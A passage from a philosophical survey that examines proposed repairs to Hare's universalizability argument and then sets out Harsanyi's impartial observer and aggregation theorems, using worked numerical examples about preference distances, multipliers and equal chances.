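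As a fallback, Hare allowed the motorist to treat the other roles as vivid dreams. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"), a reply in Polish to the philosopher Krzysztof Saja, calls such manoeuvres rather desperate. Suppose I dream that I am a prisoner and long to be free. When I think about this dream while awake, I needn't want my release in it as badly as I do while dreaming, because it's only a dream. Conditional Reflection then fails, so there is no longer a reason to acquire anyone's preference at its full strength. Hare would answer that only experiences matter and that a dream can be as intense as waking life. Rabinowicz regards this as Hare's private opinion, which can't support a general argument because many people don't share it.

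Saja suggested that we treat all the situations as real, or else imagine a world that contains all of them. Rabinowicz replies to the first suggestion that if we may not pretend to be ignorant of a truth, it is hard to see why we may pretend to know a falsehood. A judgement about the imagined world, meanwhile, may not carry over to ours, because taking turns can make a moral difference. Suppose each member of a group in turn can make a sacrifice for the others. We might well require it of each of them, since the others will have to do the same. If only one member will ever be in that position, it is much less clear that we can require it of her. The teacher might likewise owe the students more if they were all going to swap places next week.

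### The smallest change

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair in 1996. The teacher has the list (+4, −3, −2). A moral judgement has to be the same for all three situations, so he needs a list of the form (*x*, *x*, *x*). They suggest he choose the *x* that changes his preferences as little as possible.

To find it, he needs a way of measuring how far one list is from another. The familiar one is Euclidean distance, which is how we measure a straight line between two points in space. Take the difference in each position, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The root doesn't affect which *x* comes out best, so the teacher can minimise

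(4 − *x*)² + (−3 − *x*)² + (−2 − *x*)² = 3*x*² + 2*x* + 29 = 3(*x* + ⅓)² + 28⅔.

The squared term can't be negative, and it is zero when *x* = −⅓. The closest uniform list is therefore (−⅓, −⅓, −⅓), and the teacher ought to drive.

The same thing happens with any list of *n* preferences. If *m* is their mean, the sum of the squared differences from *x* equals the sum of the squared differences from *m*, plus *n*(*x* − *m*)². Only the last part depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* = *m*. Since the mean has the same sign as the sum, the smallest change leads to the utilitarian verdict. If there were more than two ways of getting to work, the teacher would have a row of three numbers for each way. The smallest change would then replace each row by its mean, and he ought to choose the option with the highest mean.

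Universalizability requires the final list to be uniform and the distance to be impartial, meaning that it mustn't matter which situation comes first on the list. Without impartiality, the teacher could count departures from his own +4 twice. The best value would then be (4 + 4 − 3 − 2)/4 = +¾, and he would be permitted to cycle.

Unlike Hare's, this proposal doesn't turn a conflict between people into a conflict within one person. The teacher never has opposed preferences about a single situation, and he doesn't extend any preference from one situation to another. Rabinowicz and Elstein both count this departure against the proposal. It also relies on Hare's view that to prescribe is to prefer, which Daskal gave up. Rabinowicz has doubts about that view too, since philosophers such as Michael Bratman distinguish desires from intentions, and accepting a prescription may also be a different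 state of mind from preferring.

The idea that the change should be small comes from theories of how to revise beliefs. A person who gives up a belief gives up something she takes to be true, so she shouldn't give up more than she has to, and it would be irresponsible to add beliefs that the new information doesn't call for. This reasoning doesn't apply to preferences unless they are really beliefs about what is valuable, a view Rabinowicz considers highly questionable. He suggests that mental economy might provide another reason, since large changes of preference may be harder to bring about than small ones. That may be true of the teacher, but an archangel would presumably find a large change as easy as a small one, so it wouldn't have this reason to keep the change small.

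### Which distance?

Even if the change ought to be small, Euclidean distance is only one way to measure it. "City-block" distance adds up the differences without squaring them. Another measure uses only the largest difference. Both are impartial in the sense that Rabinowicz and Strömberg require.

Rabinowicz compares them on the list (+6, 0, −3). The table shows how far three candidates for *x* are from this list on each measure.

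| *x* | Squared differences, added up | Plain differences, added up | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 + 0 + 9 = 45 | 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 25 + 1 + 16 = 42 | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 20.25 + 2.25 + 20.25 = 42.75 | 4.5 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 10.5 | 4.5 |

The best value overall, not just among the three candidates, is 1 under Euclidean distance, 0 under city-block distance, and 1.5 under the largest-difference measure. The Euclidean answer is the mean. The largest-difference answer is halfway between the two extremes, because moving towards one would increase the distance from the other.

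City-block distance leads to the median, the number in the middle. If *x* moves up a little from 0, it gets closer to the one number above it and further, by the same amount, from each of the two numbers at or below it, so the total distance grows. The total also grows if *x* moves down from 0. If we replace the 6 with 600, the answer is still 0.

With two people, city-block distance often gives no answer. For the motorist's list, (+3, −2), every *x* from −2 to +3 has a total distance of 5. With some of these values he should move the bicycle, and with others he should leave it alone.

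In the list (+10, −1, −1), one person badly wants something to happen and two people slightly mind. This example was made up for this discussion and is not one of Rabinowicz's.

| List | City-block (median) | Euclidean (mean) | Largest difference (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+6, 0, −3) | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |
| (+10, −1, −1) | −1 | +2⅔ | +4.5 |
| (+4, −3, −2) | −2 | −⅓ | +0.5 |

On the made-up list, the median has the same sign as the majority's preferences, while the mean has the same sign as the stronger preference. The median's sign always matches the majority's when an odd number of people are each for or against an act. So using city-block distance is in effect taking a vote, and the archangel's information about the strength of people's preferences makes no difference to whether the act ought to happen.

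The last row is the teacher's own list. He should drive according to both city-block and Euclidean distance, but cycle according to the largest-difference measure. When people disagree, the midpoint between the extremes always has the same sign as the strongest preference. The largest-difference measure therefore gives the same verdict that made one-at-a-time extension unacceptable.

Rabinowicz asks why we should prefer Euclidean distance. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so it favours a final list that isn't very far from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness. But utilitarians care about how much satisfaction there is, not how fairly it is distributed. Rabinowicz is therefore puzzled that a measure that gives some weight to fairness produces the utilitarian answer, while the measure that treats all differences equally doesn't. Adding more fairness doesn't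 make the result more utilitarian either, since the largest-difference measure also gives a result that departs from the mean. Rabinowicz writes of the explanation, "I wish I knew the answer".

Elstein isn't sure that fairness is the right word, and there is some reason to share his doubt. The differences are between numbers on the teacher's lists, which don't measure how badly anybody does. If the teacher drives, Mary gets what she wants in full, whether the number he arrived at was −⅓ or −2.

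A short calculation, which Rabinowicz doesn't give, may explain the rest. We raise the differences to some power *k* before adding them up, so that *k* = 1 is the city-block measure and *k* = 2 the Euclidean one. We then start from *x* = 0, where the teacher is neutral, and work out which way *x* should move. Each preference pulls *x* towards itself with a force equal to the rate at which its term in the sum shrinks as *x* approaches it. For a preference of strength *s*, this force is proportional to *s* raised to the power *k* − 1. The forces for the teacher's list are as follows.

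| Power *k* | Pull towards cycling | Pull towards driving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Drive |
| 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Drive |
| 3 | 16 | 9 + 4 = 13 | Cycle |

At *k* = 1 every preference has the same influence, however strong it is. At *k* = 3 its influence is proportional to the square of its strength, and as *k* grows the strongest preference eventually outweighs all the others together. Influence is proportional to strength only at *k* = 2, because squaring gives large differences exactly the extra weight this requires. That would explain why the utilitarian answer appears there.

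This also makes it harder to defend the choice of Euclidean distance. The obvious reason is that preferences ought to count in proportion to their strength, but Hare's argument was supposed to establish that. Elstein suggests a less direct reason. When our own wishes conflict, we let a particularly strong one have proportionately more influence on what we do, so averaging would extend ordinary prudence. Prudent people may well think this way, but the No-Conflict Problem arose because the teacher's three preferences are not related as one person's conflicting wishes are. If he may treat them as though they were, he can simply add them up and doesn't need a measure of distance.

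### Three partial "oughts"

Elstein's own repair keeps Hare's idea of extending preferences but has the teacher extend all of them at the same time. Rabinowicz, who learned of it from Elstein privately, thinks that it may well be the best way to fill the gap. The +4 goes to John's and Mary's situations, the −3 to the teacher's and Mary's, and the −2 to the teacher's and John's. The teacher then has all three preferences about every situation:

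(+4, −3, −2), (+4, −3, −2), (+4, −3, −2).

Each situation now contains a real conflict, because he can't both cycle and not cycle. He balances the three preferences as he would balance his own, so John's and Mary's are counted together. The total is −1 each time, and he concludes that he ought to drive.

Along the way, he can accept without contradiction both that he ought to cycle and that he ought not to, because these judgements are partial, or *pro tanto*. He ought to cycle insofar as he wants to, and ought not to insofar as John minds. Each judgement is about one aspect of the case and keeps its force even when others outweigh it, much as a promise still counts for something when an emergency forces you to break it. As far as Rabinowicz knows, Hare never considered judgements of this kind. Hare did allow some moral principles to give way, but only rough ones with exceptions, which may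 turn out not to apply to the case at all.

Rabinowicz says that he doesn't really know how to justify turning each of the teacher's preferences into a partial "ought". The teacher's final verdict is a moral judgement, so it must be the same for all three situations, but his preferences can differ between them. He can want to cycle today without wanting the teacher to cycle in the situation where he himself is John.

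Elstein answers that the teacher treats a preference as a moral reason as soon as he lets it count towards a moral judgement. Reasons are universalizable too. If John's dislike of waiting is a reason against cycling in the situation where the teacher is John, it must be an equally good reason in the actual situation, because the two differ only in who is who. Elstein thus uses universalizability to apply the preferences acquired in the imagined situations to the actual one, whereas Hare used it to apply the teacher's own preference to the imagined ones.

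This argument is convincing about reasons, since it would be very strange to think that John's boredom matters only if one is John. But it doesn't show that the teacher must count preferences as moral reasons, so it doesn't answer Munzer's objection on that point. One of the serious objections to Hare that Elstein himself lists is that Hare's argument seems to presuppose that preferences are "the raw material for morality".

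The teacher could also agree that all three preferences are reasons without accepting both that each reason weighs exactly as much as the preference is strong and that these weights add up across people. Some philosophers deny that many small inconveniences to different people can add up to outweigh one person's larger concern. Someone who holds that view can universalize it, since she would apply it in the same way if she were John or Mary. If the teacher accepts both claims about weights, he has accepted most of preference utilitarianism before he balances the preferences.

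### One situation, three points of view

The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought that none of these repairs was necessary, because there is only one situation. When the teacher imagines being John, he pictures the same three people in the same wait as John experiences it, not a different world in which somebody has changed places. "I merely switch perspectives on it", Vendler writes of the world. On his view, an "empty frame of consciousness" that any set of experiences can fill moves from one perspective to another, not the teacher with his particular body and history.

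The philosopher David Velleman quotes an argument of Vendler's for this. When Vendler imagines being Ronald Reagan, he can't be imagining that he and Reagan are the same man, because nobody can imagine something so patently impossible. Velleman similarly says that someone who imagines being Napoleon pictures the landscape at Austerlitz as Napoleon saw it, and plays no part in the scene himself.

If Vendler is right, the preferences +4, −3 and −2 are all about one journey on one morning. They then conflict, so the teacher can balance them and the No-Conflict Problem disappears.

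Elstein thinks that Vendler's argument proves too much. It no longer uses universalizability, and Vendler admits that he can't make sense of Hare's use of it. Without universalizability, the argument implies that anyone who fully understood other people's preferences would have to be a utilitarian, even if they made no moral judgements. Elstein finds this absurd. Vendler in fact assumes that a moral thinker is indifferent between perspectives, which is a substantive principle of impartiality of the kind Hare had hoped to do without. Elstein adds that even an impartial thinker needn't settle conflicts between people the way she settles conflicts among her own wishes.

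Rabinowicz finds Vendler's picture very attractive but sees a more serious problem with it. To balance the three preferences, the teacher has to hold all of them at once, from a single perspective. The teacher was supposed to acquire John's and Mary's preferences by Conditional Reflection, which Rabinowicz bases on self-concern. *Odwracanie ról* allows that this concern reaches even circumstances a person is sure will never arise. Evolution may explain why, since people who feel sure are sometimes wrong. But it is still concern for one particular person. On Vendler's view, the "I" who looks at the situation as John does is not the teacher or any other particular person, so the teacher's concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt John's −3.

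Saja disagrees. On his reading of Hare, concern is part of the meaning of "I", so calling someone "I" always involves concern for that person. Rabinowicz thinks this is too easy to be true. We usually use "I" for the person we are, so we naturally associate the word with concern, but the association is psychological and we can resist it. A thief can say, without contradicting himself, that he is going to rob Jones, that he would be very upset if he were Jones, and that this doesn't matter to him.

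Saja could reply that the thief has only worked out what Jones would feel, as an outsider, and has not really imagined it in the first person. Rabinowicz doubts that the thief's imagination falls short in this way. Current theories treat empathy as a kind of simulation, in which we run our own mind "off-line" as a model of someone else's. They describe this as putting oneself in the other person's place, which is also how Hare describes his thought experiments. The thief may be very good at this and still not care. Rabinowicz thinks that excluding him would require equating empathy with sympathy, which Hare wouldn't have been prepared to do. But Rabinowicz isn't entirely sure whether he or Saja is right.

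Elstein believes Hare can accept Vendler's picture and keep Conditional Reflection. Elstein uses the idea of a *centred world*, which is a possible world together with a place and time in it that fix a point of view. Suppose you know that one of two patients in a ward will have a painful operation at noon. You may know everything else about the ward and still care a great deal whether that patient is you. Your concern is with a fact about centred worlds, and Elstein holds that prudence in general is concerned with such facts. When the teacher imagines being John, he considers the same world with a different centre. Elstein takes universalizability and Conditional Reflection to apply to cases understood as centred worlds.

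The proposal gives the teacher something to have separate preferences about, but the ward also shows how much prudence depends on *which* centre is one's own. John's point of view isn't the teacher's and never will be, so it remains unclear why the teacher's self-concern should extend to it. If the three preferences concern three centred worlds, they are again about different things, and the teacher would still need Elstein's partial "oughts", or some other repair, to bring them into conflict.

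Rabinowicz faces a dilemma. If being John is a different situation for the teacher, Conditional Reflection may give him John's preference, but that preference has no bearing on today's journey without a further premise, about small changes or partial "oughts", to connect them. If it is the same situation from another point of view, John's preference does bear on the journey, but the teacher's concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt it. A teacher who is fond of John might adopt it anyway, but Hare wanted an argument that would also work on a teacher who is not.

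## An equal chance of being anyone: Harsanyi's impartial observer

A judge who may turn out to be John has a selfish reason to care how long he waits. John Harsanyi (1920–2000), a Hungarian-American economist, built a theory of moral judgement on this idea. Persson's suggestion that the motorist set aside his knowledge of who he is rests on the same idea. Harsanyi argued that an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who chooses rationally among gambles, must rank societies by their members' average utility.

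The economist William Vickrey had made a similar argument in 1945, but his observer knew much more about herself. As Mongin explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), Vickrey asked which economy a person would join if she had an equal chance of taking each member's place. He later compared her to an immigrant who doesn't know what she will earn. But she knows her own tastes and judges every income by them. If she is unusually cautious, she will choose a safe, equal society for people who might have preferred to take more risk. The utilitarian formula follows only if everyone has the same attitude to risk.

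Harsanyi's first paper on the subject, published in 1953, didn't clearly differ from Vickrey's on this point. Two years later, in a footnote, he required the observer to judge each position by "the attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position", which meant that she no longer knew even what her own tastes would be.

### Ranking lives as well as societies

Such an observer needs *extended preferences*, which rank pairs of an outcome and a person. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls these pairs histories. In an example from *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016), Makena likes meat better than fish and Laurence likes fish better than meat. An observer with extended preferences can rank four options: eating meat as Makena, eating fish as Makena, eating meat as Laurence, and eating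 fish as Laurence, in each case with that person's tastes.

Voorhoeve calls Laurence's own preference for fish a limited preference, because only his situation changes while his tastes stay the same. The observer can copy it. But she must also decide whether she would rather be Makena with meat or Laurence with fish, and neither person's ranking of meals helps with that. The economist Amartya Sen gave a harder example, the choice between eating pork as a devout Muslim and eating beef as a devout Hindu.

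### The theorem, step by step

Suppose Dora farms beside a river and Emil fishes in it. Their village can build a dam, build a low weir, or leave the river alone. Let *V*(*x*, *j*) be the value the observer gives to being person *j* in society *x*. Harsanyi's argument has three steps.

1. *Expected utility.* The observer's preferences among gambles are coherent, including gambles over who she will be. The value of a gamble is therefore the average of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.
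2. *Acceptance.* If the observer knows that she will be Dora, she ranks all prospects, gambles included, as Dora does. The values *V*(*x*, Dora) must then form an expected-utility function for Dora. Any two such functions differ only in their zero and unit, so if *u* is Dora's own function, *V*(*x*, Dora) = *a* × *u*(*x*) + *b*, for some positive *a* and some *b*. The same goes for Emil, with an *a* and a *b* of his own.
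3. *Equal chance.* To judge a society of *n* people, the observer treats it as a gamble in which she has probability 1/*n* of being each of them.

Together, these give the value of a society:

*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *b*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*ₙ].

Acceptance plays much the same role here as Conditional Reflection did for Hare, but it is weaker. Hare's motorist had to acquire the cyclist's preference at its full strength. Harsanyi's observer has to reproduce only the order of Dora's preferences and the proportions between them, which Dora's choices among gambles reveal. The strength of Dora's preferences relative to Emil's depends on the multipliers *a*, which the three steps don't fix.

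The table shows how much this matters. Each person's own scale runs from 0 to 1, and the *b* terms are zero.

| | Dam | Weir | Free river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's own scale | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Emil's own scale | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Average, both multipliers 1 | 0.5 | **0.65** | 0.5 |
| Average, Dora's multiplier 3 | **1.5** | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Average, Emil's multiplier 3 | 0.5 | 1.35 | **1.5** |

All three averages agree with everything Dora and Emil would say or choose for themselves, and yet each recommends a different policy.

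A particular observer has definite multipliers because she has definite extended preferences. Given an equal chance of being Dora or Emil, she would be better off with the dam than with the free river by Dora's multiplier if she is Dora, and worse off by Emil's if she is Emil. She will therefore choose the dam exactly when Dora's multiplier is larger. But the village's original question was whether Dora's gain outweighs Emil's loss, and the theorem expresses the observer's answer as a formula without giving her a reason for it.

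The *b* terms don't affect the choice. An observer who would much rather be Emil than Dora, whatever happens to the river, might give him a *b* of 10. This adds 5 to every average without changing their order. Greaves and Lederman distinguish *level* comparisons, about who is better off, from *unit* comparisons, about who gains or loses more. Harsanyi's formula needs only unit comparisons when the population is fixed. Some unit comparisons seem easy. If Donald gives five dollars to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, he surely loses much less than a child who gets a net can expect to gain. But it is hard to derive even such an obvious comparison from preferences.

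Another question is how much of a person's ranking the observer should accept. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) notes that in Edi Karni and John Weymark's version of the theorem, the observer accepts people's rankings of entire social alternatives, including what they want for each other. If Dora favours the weir partly for Emil's sake, his interests count twice, once through his ranking and once through hers. The paper instead proposes giving each person the final say only over their own outcomes.

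### A weighted sum without imagined identities

In 1955, Harsanyi published another theorem, now usually called the aggregation theorem, which reaches a similar formula without requiring the judge to imagine being any of the people. It assumes that the judge and every member of the society have coherent preferences among gambles over societies. The only link between the judge's preferences and the members' is a Pareto condition: if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the judge. The judge's expected-utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant.

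With two people, the reason is fairly simple. If two gambles give Dora the same utility and also give Emil the same utility, both are indifferent, so the judge must be indifferent as well. The judge's score for a gamble therefore depends only on the pair of utilities that Dora and Emil get from it. Now toss a fair coin between any two gambles. Dora's utility for the coin toss is halfway between her utilities for the two gambles, Emil's is halfway between his, and the judge's score is halfway between the judge's two scores. The same holds for any other odds. A score that depends only on the pair of utilities, and always mixes in proportion like this, must have the form

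*a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + *b*.

(Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways.)

If the judge must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does, we can choose weights that are never negative, though Ben's could still be zero. A stronger condition requires the judge to side with anyone who has a preference that nobody opposes. This makes every weight positive, but one person's weight can still be a million times another's.

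This theorem applies to the archangel, who knows exactly who everyone is. If the archangel's preferences among gambles are coherent and it never goes against a preference everyone shares, then however it reasons, its preferences will fit some weighted sum of people's utilities. That is a strong result from modest premises, but it doesn't show that the weights are fair or what fair weights would be.

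Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, give an example with two groups of equal size and two options, *a* and *b*. Everyone's utility for *b* is zero. In the first group, 90 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for *a* and the rest have −1. In the second, 30 per cent have 1 and 70 per cent have −1. The groups' average utilities for *a* are 0.8 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4, so *a* wins. Tripling every utility in the second group changes its average to −1.2 and the total to −0.4, so *b* wins, although everyone would still make the same choices.

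Their own solution is to combine people's choices instead of their utilities. Since 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would choose *a*, a planner who weights the groups equally chooses *a* with probability 0.6. This needs no common unit of utility, but the planner ignores how strongly people feel unless he or she can judge that some other way and adjusts the weights accordingly.

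### When the judge sometimes overrules everyone

Real judges may not respect unanimity perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) weakens the Pareto condition to allow for this. If everyone ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, the judge may still prefer *y*, but by no more than a fixed amount ε on the judge's own utility scale. He proves that the judge's utility function is then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights.

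One of his examples, with a story added here, shows how this works. Gina wants the town to build a pool and Hal doesn't. If there is no pool, the town will repaint its hall blue or white. Neither Gina nor Hal cares which color it chooses, but the judge slightly prefers white.

| | Pool | Blue hall | White hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 × Hal + 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

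The judge gives scores 0.1 apart to options between which everyone is indifferent, and the weighted sum in the last row is always within 0.05 of the judge's score. If the judge scored the blue hall at 0 instead, the gap would span the judge's whole scale, and no weighted sum would be close enough to the judge's scores to be useful.

So Harsanyi's conclusion still approximately holds when the judge has a small preference that nobody shares. Whenever the weighted sum favours an option by more than ε, the judge favours it too, although in closer cases the judge may favour either option. The weights are no easier to find, though. In the example, the judge sides almost entirely with Hal, but because Gina and Hal want exactly opposite things, weights of 1 for Gina and 1.9 for Hal would fit the judge's scores just as well as 0 and 0.9.

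### Do gambles measure how much people want things?

Both theorems add up expected-utility numbers, which come from people's choices among gambles. Sen and Weymark objected that these numbers don't necessarily measure how satisfied people are or how strongly they prefer one thing to another.

Suppose we could measure satisfaction directly, in the same units for everyone. One policy would give two people satisfactions of 9 and 0, and another would give them 4 each.

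| Satisfactions | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 |

A utilitarian who cares about total satisfaction chooses the first policy. But suppose both people are cautious, and the square root of their satisfaction represents their choices among gambles. Each is indifferent between a satisfaction of 4 for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, although the gamble offers 8 on average. Harsanyi's observer, with equal multipliers, adds the square roots and chooses the second policy. She maximises a sum, as utilitarians do, but it isn't a sum of satisfaction. Sen concluded that Harsanyi's theorems have only a superficial connection with utilitarianism.

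The problem gets worse if people differ in how cautious they are. Let David be cautious in the way just described, while Carol cares only about her average satisfaction. Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Carol and being David when both have a satisfaction of 16, and also when both have 0. By the first step of Harsanyi's argument, she must also be indifferent when both face an even chance of 16 or 0. But Carol thinks this gamble is as good as 8 for certain, while David thinks it is only as good as 4. By acceptance, the observer must then be indifferent between being Carol with 8 and being David with 4. So if she thought equal satisfactions were equally good whoever has them, she couldn't satisfy all of Harsanyi's axioms.

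Simon Grant and colleagues changed the axioms in 2010 to allow for this. Berens and Chochua explain in *The Impartial Observer Under Uncertainty* that in the revised theory the observer may prefer to face a gamble as Carol rather than as David, even if she doesn't mind which of them gets each possible result. She transforms each person's expected utility using a curve, which can differ from person to person, before averaging. The result resembles Harsanyi's formula, but the curves, like the multipliers, come from the observer. The revision also deals with an objection about fairness, which belongs with the case of two equal claimants.

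A defender of Harsanyi could say that gambles do measure the strength of preferences. Greaves and Lederman call this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis and note that philosophers such as John Broome have defended it. If Dora would risk losing the weir for even a small chance of the dam, this is surely some evidence that she wants the dam very much, though it is weaker evidence if she takes every gamble she is offered. Mongin suggests adding facts about the intensity of preferences to the theory from the start. With suitable axioms connecting intensities to gambles, the numbers would measure both, which answers the objection "at least at the logical level". This leaves open whether people's intensities and gambles really are connected in this way.

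The objection also has a moral side. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) considers a simple society in which each person's utility depends only on his or her own money. Harsanyi's axiom implies that the ethical attitude to risk there must be the same as the individual one. Harsanyi once said that when we act for others, we have to follow "higher standards of rationality" than in our private affairs. The paper argues that his axiom makes this harder, because it does not allow society to be more cautious than its members.

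This seems a good point about governments, which often have reason to be careful with other people's money. But a judge who is more careful with Dora's money than she wants to be is no longer following her preferences. If the judge's task is to represent those preferences, Harsanyi's axiom is harder to give up. However, following Dora's choices among gambles may be a different task from giving her preferences their true strength.

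### Why an equal chance?

Mongin finds two further weak points, one of which is the equal chance. Harsanyi starts from impartiality, interprets it as not knowing who one is, and then treats that ignorance as an equal probability of being each person. The last step uses a principle associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one more likely than another.

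The principle has well-known problems. Suppose the observer knows only that a society contains one landowner and nine labourers. She could give each of the ten people a probability of one tenth, or give "landowner" and "labourer" a half each. Her ignorance doesn't favour either answer. The moral principle that everyone matters equally is a good reason to count people rather than occupations, but it doesn't follow from her ignorance. Mongin objects that reading the equal chance as a moral principle "begs too much of the conclusion", since equal weights were part of what the argument was meant to establish.

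He works out the case where the observer instead uses her own probabilities of being each person, which then become the weights. With multipliers of 1, an observer who thinks she has a three-quarters chance of being Dora will choose the dam, just as she did in the table when Dora's multiplier was 3. The advantage of his version is that we can separate how likely she thinks she is to be Dora from how much is at stake for her if she is, by comparing her preferences about societies with her preferences about lotteries whose odds she has been told. The weights are then no longer arbitrary for that observer, but they are usually unequal and differ between observers.

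An observer who knows still less might be unable to settle on one set of probabilities. Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil modelled such an observer in 2008. Berens and Chochua report that she considers a set of identity lotteries and, under some further assumptions, ranks societies by a mixture of Harsanyi's average and the utility of the worst-off person, whose position John Rawls thought should have priority. Suppose two societies have utilities (9, 0) and (4, 4), and the average has a weight of *t* and the worst-off person's utility a weight of 1 − *t*. The first society scores 4.5*t* and the second scores 4, so the first ranks higher only if *t* is more than 8/9. This observer also has to know who is worst off, so the *b* terms, which Harsanyi could ignore, now matter.

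### Borrowing people's beliefs

So far, the members of society have disagreed about what they want but not about the facts. Berens and Chochua's observer also takes on each person's beliefs when she imagines being that person. Their main example is based on a 2005 case in which four American soldiers on a secret mission in Afghanistan met some goatherds and had to decide whether to kill them or let them go and risk being betrayed. The soldiers released the goatherds, the Taliban found out, and three of the soldiers died.

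In the model, three soldiers rank the possible outcomes the same way but differ in how uncertain they are about whether the goatherds will talk. Killing the goatherds has a value of 0.577 for each soldier. Letting them go has values of 0.595, 0.592 and 0.572, so two soldiers favour it and one doesn't. The observer narrowly favours letting them go, with a score of 0.875 against 0.871. However, it is hard to call the observer impartial, because she could be any of the three soldiers but never one of the goatherds, whose lives are also at stake.

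An archangel would presumably know whether the goatherds were going to talk, and would not need the soldiers' guesses. But for a less informed judge, combining beliefs and tastes separately also causes trouble. Nascimento cites Mongin's result that, if people differ enough in both beliefs and tastes, a judge who always respects unanimity may have to take all its beliefs from one person and all its tastes from one person. Under Nascimento's weaker condition, the judge can average people's beliefs, provided that their tastes are nearly the same.

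### What is it to prefer being someone else?

The argument assumes that the observer can have preferences about being Dora or Emil. Greaves and Lederman ask what such a preference could be. When Makena prefers being herself with meat to being Laurence with fish, she can't be comparing her dinner with a situation in which she *is* Laurence, because she knows no such situation is possible.

Adler suggested that she is making a judgement about who is better off. But Harsanyi's followers wanted to base such judgements on preferences, so Adler's suggestion would defeat their purpose. Voorhoeve suggested that we imagine Makena with such severe amnesia that she doesn't know which of the two she is, and ask which news she would prefer: that she is Makena and has ordered meat, or that she is Laurence and has ordered fish. He thought this approach might fail if a person can't survive a complete change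 of tastes.

Greaves and Lederman think there is a simpler answer. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had learned which person in the shop he was. We already need some account of beliefs like this, and the same account should work for preferences. Greaves and Lederman use centred worlds, which Elstein used to defend Hare. Makena compares a world seen from her own position with a world seen from Laurence's. She doesn't need amnesia, or any other kind of ignorance, because people can have preferences about things they know won't happen, as when somebody with an incurable illness prefers to be well.

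If this is right, extended preferences make sense, and Harsanyi's observer can have them while knowing who she is. She has to pretend not to know only to give herself an equal chance of being anyone.

### Would every observer rank lives alike?

Mongin's other weak point is that Harsanyi needs all observers to have the *same* extended preferences. Otherwise, each of them has her own multipliers, and one impartial observer can recommend the dam while another recommends leaving the river alone. (How to combine their rankings is a question for the case about judges who disagree.)

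Harsanyi's argument for a shared ranking rests on the causes of people's tastes. If Dora and Emil have different tastes, something must have made them different, such as their genes or upbringing. He therefore included these causes in the observer's comparison. She compares farming under the influences that made Dora who she is with fishing under the influences that made Emil who he is. The laws of psychology, which are the same for everyone, determine how much satisfaction each combination produces, so Harsanyi concluded that the function describing this "must be the same for all individuals". He admitted that nobody knows these laws in enough detail, but he thought only this ignorance could make informed observers disagree.

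Broome's reply is the title of his 1993 paper, *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Greaves and Lederman illustrate it with one of Broome's examples. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and would rather be an academic than a banker. Neil has the opposite preference. If each option also includes the tastes that suit it and the upbringing that produces those tastes, Olga still prefers the academic's life, because she doesn't think much of being rich and caring about riches. Neil still prefers the banker's. Olga's upbringing is now part of the description of one option, but it also shaped the preferences she is choosing with, and describing it doesn't remove that effect.

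To remove this effect, Harsanyi would have to imagine an observer with no upbringing. It isn't clear why such an observer would prefer one life over another.

Mongin raises a different objection, which grants Harsanyi's psychological laws. He adapts a La Fontaine fable in which a worried banker envies a cheerful shoemaker, and adds that the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both men could know everything about psychology and agree exactly on how well each life satisfies the person who lives it. They would then make the same predictions, but predicting that the shoemaker's wishes will come true more often doesn't imply that anybody would prefer to be the shoemaker.

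We could replace the observer's preferences with these shared measurements of satisfaction. Mongin thinks this is the more promising way to get agreement, but we would no longer have a theorem that derives the formula from preferences. We would have to argue directly that satisfaction is what matters and that we should average it. Broome goes further in *Extended preferences* (1998) and rejects the view that all our information about people's well-being comes from their preferences, because preferences can't support comparisons between people.

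### If I were you, I still wouldn't

Olga's attitude is also a problem for acceptance, the second step of the theorem. Suppose she considers the case in which she has a banker's tastes. Acceptance requires her to want to be a banker in that case. But she may think so little of those tastes that she would rather be an academic and have them frustrated. The vegetarian from the cattle farm posed the same problem for Conditional Reflection.

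Harsanyi defended acceptance by appealing to "consumers' sovereignty", the idea that a person's own preferences determine what is good for her. Greaves and Lederman answer that one can respect a person's choices without sharing them. Quinn may think that Petra has every right to order meat and still prefer to eat fish in the case in which he is Petra, with all her tastes. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that an observer has to imagine becoming the other person and so must get the same utility as that person, but two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react differently.

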